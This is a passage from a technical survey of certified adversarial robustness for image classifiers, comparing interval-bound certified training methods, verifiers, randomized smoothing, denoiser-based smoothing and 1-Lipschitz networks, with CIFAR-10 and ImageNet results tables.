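In the one-input example, the attack finds a margin of 0.5 and the full box gives −0.5. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP trains on a margin of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so there is much less pressure to shrink the weights. For SABR, suppose the small box has a half-width of 0.2. The attack ends at x = 1, so the box covers 0.6 to 1. The second ReLU is off throughout that range, and the bound is exactly 0.5.

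However, these losses no longer bound the worst case, so robustness has to be proved after training. For example, a narrow notch near x = −0.5 lies outside the small box, so SABR's loss can be low on a network that isn't robust.

### Proving robustness after training

That proof comes from a complete verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time. Current complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole ball. If the bound is too loose, it picks a ReLU whose input range spans zero and splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. Within each case that ReLU is linear, so the bound is tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an adversarial example.

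One split is enough for the one-input example. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs zero, and even the interval bound gives 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The case where x is at most 0 works the same way. But in a large network, the number of cases can double with every ReLU that needs splitting.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* first runs AutoAttack on each correctly classified image. If the attack fails, the image goes through a series of increasingly compute-intensive verifiers, starting with IBP and ending with branch and bound, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For the paper's CIFAR-10 networks, this took about ten hours at 8/255 and three days at 2/255.

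### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use a teacher network to guide the training of the network that will be certified, called the student. The teacher has the same architecture and is trained with PGD. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-DIST, which adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. The penalty grows with the distance between the output of the student's last hidden layer on altered images and that of the teacher's on the clean image.

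*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* proposes AD-CERT, which keeps the interval loss of MTL-IBP but changes the attack term. The student's class probabilities on the attacked image have to match the teacher's on the clean image. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the margin, whereas with an ordinary label a larger margin always lowers the loss. The finite target may help because larger margins tend to need larger weights, which widen the boxes.

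The table gives CIFAR-10 results that the AD-CERT paper collected, mostly from a benchmark that retuned the older methods. It also includes SortNet, an architecture in which no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a large enough margin between the top two scores certifies the prediction.

| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
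|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, adding an attack to plain IBP training raised certified accuracy by about eight points and standard accuracy by about eleven. At 8/255, it raised certified accuracy by almost nothing, and the newer methods mainly recovered some standard accuracy.

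Progress has been larger on small ImageNet images. At 1/255, De Palma reports an average certified accuracy of 14.12% and a standard accuracy of 28.62% for CC-DIST, roughly double the 2018 figures. The teacher model from one of these runs had a standard accuracy of 40.30%.

### The gap on one architecture

The AD-CERT paper separates the effect of the training method from that of network size by reporting each student next to its teacher. Both are seven-layer convolutional networks, and the results below are for CIFAR-10:

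| Radius | Network | Standard | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

At 8/255, the student's AutoAttack and certified accuracy differ by only 0.85 points, so even a perfect verifier would add less than a point.

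The student's AutoAttack accuracy is 5.30 points below the teacher's. This gap is an estimate of the robustness lost by training for certification. The true loss may be smaller, because AutoAttack may miss more adversarial examples on the teacher than on the student.

By far the largest difference is in standard accuracy, where the student is 19.86 points behind. This gap depends on the teacher. Another teacher in the same paper had 78.95% standard accuracy and slightly better AutoAttack accuracy, and its student was about 25 points behind, so "about 20 points" is at the low end.

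At 2/255, the student loses 9.46 points of standard accuracy and 4.02 points of AutoAttack accuracy, and 3.31 points remain unproved. The loss of standard accuracy is half as large as at 8/255, while the unproved part is about four times as large. This fits the training settings, where α was 0.5 at 8/255 and 0.01 at 2/255. With less weight on the intervals, the network keeps more of its accuracy but is harder to verify.

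The "about 0%" for the teachers comes from running the verifier on only the first ten images, for up to 1,000 seconds each. It proved none of them robust, but that doesn't show that they have adversarial examples. De Palma ran a similar check on 500 images and certified 0.0% for a PGD-trained teacher at 8/255 and 1.2% at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same check at 1/255 certified 17.4%. Verifiers can thus certify some images for PGD-trained networks, but almost none at the usual CIFAR-10 radii.

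At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% is higher than the student's accuracy under attack and only 1.6 points below the teacher's. Among small networks at this radius, requiring a proof therefore reduces robust accuracy only slightly if one is free to choose the architecture, but it still lowers standard accuracy by nearly 19 points. At 2/255, SortNet is well behind the other recent methods, so its design is not a general solution.

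### More data and larger networks

The gap between these results and the 73.71% record for adversarial training at 8/255 is much wider. Most of it comes from scale, since the small PGD-trained teacher itself reached only 41.99%. It remains an open question whether certified training can use more data and larger networks in the same way.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tested the effect of extra training data in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024). They supplemented CIFAR-10 with up to ten million images from a generative model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 rose to 41.78%, 1.39 points above the previous best published result. Improvements mostly levelled off at around one million generated images. On the harder CIFAR-100, SortNet improved from 9.2% to 17.28%.

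The extra images helped most with networks that had fit their training images much better than their test images. At the longest training time, SortNet gained about five points without dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, and less than two with it. Altstidl and colleagues also tried adding generated data to a training method based on bound propagation, which then performed much worse. They don't settle why, but one possible reason is that such networks already fit their existing images poorly, so new images don't address their main problem.

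Interval bounds are difficult to use on larger networks because the boxes tend to widen at every layer. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard 18-layer residual network with the small convolutional networks common in certified training. Before training, the residual network's interval loss was more than ten billion times that of the small networks. Plain IBP could not be applied directly in that setup.

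The same paper shows that certified training can give more robustness to attacks than adversarial training. With the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, plain IBP had an AutoAttack accuracy of 16.73%, compared with 15.14% for training on ten-step PGD. IBP's certified accuracy was nearly as high. The two methods were about level at 16/255, but at the usual 8/255 PGD training was far ahead, with 40.14% against 29.43%. It was also ahead on CIFAR-100 at 24/255. IBP's advantage therefore appears only on the easier dataset, at radii so large that both methods fail on most images.

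De Palma and colleagues also found that interval bounds can improve adversarial training when no certificate is needed. Adding a suitably tuned interval term to one-step adversarial training prevented the sudden collapse in robustness that often occurs with this method. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, the combination produced more robust networks than training on five-step PGD, and took less time.

### One setting per method

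Every method in this section has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, yet papers usually report results for a single choice of settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that this makes comparisons unreliable. A new method can look better because its designers tuned it more carefully or chose a different balance between the two accuracies.

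*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* searched automatically for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither standard nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. Every method had the same search budget. Many of the settings found this way beat the published results on both measures. SABR was generally better when standard accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did. Recent progress was also smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at large radii. According to the paper's lay summary, earlier evaluations had underestimated older methods in particular.

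The two teacher-based methods show how much this can matter. In the AD-CERT paper, CC-DIST trained with AD-CERT's settings and teacher had a certified accuracy of 59.80% at 2/255, 5.40 points below AD-CERT. De Palma's own runs of CC-DIST averaged 64.43%, so most of the gap disappears when CC-DIST has settings that suit it. The AD-CERT paper acknowledges that further tuning could narrow the gap.

The teacher-student comparison also uses one setting per student. In AD-CERT's tests on TinyImageNet, lowering α steadily raised standard and AutoAttack accuracy, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. A user who accepts lower certified accuracy can therefore recover some of the lost standard accuracy.

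Small differences in certified accuracy deserve little weight. At 8/255, the five methods for ordinary ReLU networks in the table above are within 0.56 points of each other, while three training runs of MTL-IBP varied by ±0.90 points.

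## Randomized smoothing and certificates for large networks

Interval and linear bounds are computed layer by layer, and they loosen as the network grows. On downscaled ImageNet images, the first interval-trained network reached a certified accuracy of only 6.13%. Randomized smoothing instead treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and counts how often the network predicts each class.

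Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a provable defense and used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Bai Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee, but both gave smaller radii than the counts of the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input can support. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius those counts can support.

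### A vote under noise

Take any classifier f as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

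R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The guarantee applies to g, not f, as the one-input example from the earlier sections shows. That network is right whenever |x| is below 1.5. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, a noisy copy stays in that range with probability 0.9973, so R is 0.5 × 2.78 = 1.39, slightly less than the true distance of 1.5. If the network is also wrong in a notch 0.1 wide around x = −0.5, about 4.8% of the noisy copies land there, which lowers p_A to 0.949 and R to 0.82. The notch is still within this radius, so f is wrong at some inputs where g is certified to be right.

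The certified range now includes the notch, and the certificate is still correct. At x = −0.5 the base classifier is wrong, but about 90% of the noisy copies of that point land where it is right, so the majority vote is right. A notch this narrow can't change the majority, so there is no need to find it or rule it out.

### The worst case is a half-space

For the two-class proof, suppose that f returns class A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, and that nothing else about f is known. An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the centre of the noise to x + δ. The smoothed classifier still returns A if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ, so the proof must find the smallest that this share can be.

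1. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance.
2. The worst region for class A therefore contains the points with the lowest ratios, which are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Swapping some of them for points beyond the boundary, with the same share of the old cloud, can only increase the share of the new one. This is the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.
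3. For this half-space to hold a share p of the old cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ. It then holds a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the new cloud.
4. That share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With more than two classes, the same argument shows that the worst-case region for the runner-up is a half-space on the far side. The runner-up's share is therefore at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this upper bound equal to the lower bound on the top class's share gives the general formula for R.

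Cohen and colleagues call the bound tight because, for any shift longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly these values of p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its answer. Nobody can therefore prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. A particular smoothed classifier may still be robust well beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct one whose answer never changes, although the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius for it.

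### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the certificate relies on sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the guessed class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

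The new copies matter because a class that wins a small sample partly by luck would look too probable in that sample. If the guess is wrong, the bound is almost always below one half, and the procedure abstains. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image.

If σ is 0.5 and f returns the guessed class on 90,300 of the 100,000 copies, then the lower bound on p_A is about 0.90 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

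The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the best lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit only to about 4.3σ. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

### ImageNet at full resolution

An ordinary network sees no noisy images in training and classifies them badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on images with the same amount of noise. With a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, they obtained these results on 500 ImageNet test images:

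| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 1 | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

The paper's summary table pairs radius 2 with σ = 0.5 and a standard accuracy of 57%. That must be a mistake, since σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above 1.9, and the appendix gives the values shown here.

An ℓ2 change of 1 can alter a thousand pixel values by eight brightness steps each. On CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, smoothing certified 43% of images, and its standard accuracy was 66%. It also beat Wong and colleagues' linear bound at all but the smallest radii, even when both used the same small architecture.

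Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card. At that rate, the full validation set of 50,000 images would take 64 days, which explains why the evaluation used a sample of 500. Prediction needs far fewer noisy copies of each image than certification does. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image and was right 65% of the time at σ = 0.25.

### The deployed classifier can abstain

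The theorem describes an ideal classifier that always returns the true winner of the vote. A deployed classifier has to estimate the winner from a sample of noisy copies of the image, and it abstains when the vote is too close to call. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make the deployed classifier abstain without leaving the certified radius, by changing the image so that the correct class gets only just over half the vote. The ideal classifier would still be correct, but a deployed one that uses 100 copies, with two classes competing, requires at least 67 votes for the winner and so will nearly always abstain. The guarantee therefore rules out wrong answers, apart from the small sampling error, but not abstentions.

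Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a comfortable lead. In the example with σ = 0.5, requiring three quarters of the vote instead of half would shrink the radius from 0.64 to about 0.30.

To see how conservative the certificates are, they also ran a PGD attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radius R. The attack succeeded on 17% of certified images at 1.5R and on 53% at 2R, so for about half the images the certificate is within a factor of two of the true radius. The other half may be more robust, or the attack may have been too weak, since it maximised an average loss instead of directly trying to change the majority prediction.

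### Converting ℓ2 radii to ℓ∞

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Changing each value by ε produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of √150,528 × ε, or about 388ε. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of only 0.33/255, a third of one brightness step. The 49% above can't be compared with the ℓ∞ results in earlier sections.

Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the usual choice on CIFAR-10, would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2 at this resolution. Even if every noisy copy received the same label, σ would have to be 3.2 on pixel values from 0 to 1, which would leave very little of the image visible.

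Smoothing gives better ℓ∞ certificates at small radii than one might expect. Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of almost 1/255. De Palma's recent interval-based method certified 14.12% at 1/255, on images with about a twelfth as many pixels. The networks and resolutions differ too much for a close comparison.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Three theorems from 2020 largely rule this out for ℓ∞ in high dimension:

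- Greg Yang and colleagues proved that a certificate based only on the class probabilities under noise can't achieve useful certified accuracy once the ℓ∞ radius exceeds a constant divided by √d, where d is the number of pixel values.
- Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that noise giving ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier must have a variance that grows at least like ε²d in nearly every pixel.
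- Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of noise that is independent across pixels, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks like 1/√d. Gaussian noise already does this well, up to a constant factor.

All three limits have the same geometric cause. Shifting every pixel by ε moves the noise cloud by ε√d, and the old and new clouds hardly overlap unless the noise also grows as √d. A certificate that used more information about the base classifier could in principle escape these limits.

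Higher resolution alone does not weaken the ℓ∞ guarantee, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Cohen and colleagues show that when an image's width and height double, averaging each block of four pixels allows σ to double without changing the vote. The certified ℓ2 radius and √d both double, so the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same.

### Adding adversarial training and a denoiser

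The certificate depends only on how well the base classifier handles noise, which later work has tried to improve. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues combined smoothing with adversarial training. They ran PGD against the smoothed classifier, averaging predictions over several noisy copies of each image at every step, and trained the base classifier on noisy versions of the images the attack found. With a ResNet-50, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. The attack is used only in training, so a weak one can lower certified accuracy but can't invalidate a certificate.

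*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, with no new training for either. The denoiser comes from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The method finds the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, removes all the noise in a single pass, and classifies the result. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser and a classifier combined.

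The classifier they used has a standard accuracy of 88.6% without the denoiser, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which reuses it. With the denoiser, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

The denoiser estimates the noise imperfectly, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with another form of adversarial training. The method changes a random noise sample in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising (one step is usually enough), then fine-tunes the classifier on the result.

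The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii. The two denoiser rows come from tests by Hedayatnia and colleagues, who used a smaller classifier than the one used in 2022.

| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| PGD on the smoothed classifier (Salman and colleagues) | 56% | 45% | 28% | 20% |
| Denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
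| Denoiser, fine-tuned on adversarial noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Standard accuracy in the last row is 79% at the two smaller radii and 68% at the two larger ones. These are very good figures for a certified ImageNet classifier, but they come from only 100 test images. The standard error on the 74% is over four points, and the six-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning is a difference of six images. The gain over the 71% from 2022 is only three points.

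Much of the improvement since 2019 also comes from larger models and more training data. The denoiser alone has 552 million parameters and has to run on every noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues' method, which uses no denoiser, is still slightly ahead at ℓ2 radius 0.5 (63.4% to 62.8%), but the denoiser is ahead at radius 1 (46.6% to 39.6%).

Smoothing is also spreading beyond image classifiers. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to safety filters that judge an image and its accompanying text together, with separate limits on changes to the pixels and the text.

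### Deterministic certificates at a billion parameters

The main alternative to randomized smoothing for ℓ2 is a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can't change by more than its input does. As with SortNet, which is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, a large enough margin between the top two class scores certifies the prediction. The certificate takes one run of the network and no sampling.

A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz, but the certificate is useful only if the layers don't shrink differences between images much. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input, preserve lengths. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to require so much computation that most of these networks stayed small.

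*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a faster method to keep matrices orthogonal during training. An ordinary gradient step would destroy orthogonality, so the method multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead. It approximates the rotation with a few matrix products and corrects the accumulated error after every pass through the data. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, the network shifts some of its channels sideways or vertically by one position, which also preserves lengths.

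This made it possible to train a network with two billion parameters on ImageNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, the network reached 41.2% certified accuracy and 57.0% standard accuracy. A version trained for radius 1 reached 22.4% certified and 41.0% standard accuracy, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for the earlier deterministic baseline.

At radius 1, however, Cohen and colleagues had reached 37% certified accuracy in 2019 with a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. The deterministic guarantee still lowers accuracy a lot. Scale may narrow the gap, because certified accuracy was still rising with network width in Hu and colleagues' tests. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, and its gains stopped after 64 layers.

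Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance would take many more samples. But with 100,000 samples, lowering it from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of samples restores the radius. Their objection to the computation required is stronger, since smoothing needs thousands of runs per certificate and LipNeXt needs one. A system that must certify every input as it arrives could use LipNeXt but probably not smoothing.

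### A hybrid with an unproved step

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine the two approaches in a network called HyCAS, which uses layers with a limited rate of change and adds random noise both to the image and inside the network. They report certified accuracies on ImageNet of 55.6% at radius 0.5, 41.1% at 1 and 24.8% at 2. For ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 on chest X-rays, they report an AutoAttack accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 74.2% for adversarial training.

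The certificate assumes that no class score, averaged over the internal noise, can change more than twice as fast as the input. The gap between the top two scores then shrinks at most four times as fast as the input changes, so the certified radius is the gap divided by four. Dhar and colleagues prove the factor of two for a single block but apply it to a whole stack of blocks, where the factors multiply. Ten such blocks could amplify a change 1,024 times. Dhar and colleagues themselves note that a block can double the network's overall factor. Without a separate proof for the whole stack, their certified accuracies are not guarantees.

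The comparison with plain smoothing also seems to contain an error. For σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, it lists plain smoothing's certified accuracy as 45.9%, 36.8% and 28.7% at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Cohen and colleagues reported 46%, 37% and 29% at twice those radii. With the original figures, HyCAS's lead at radius 0.5 falls from about 19 points to about 7, even if its certificates are valid.
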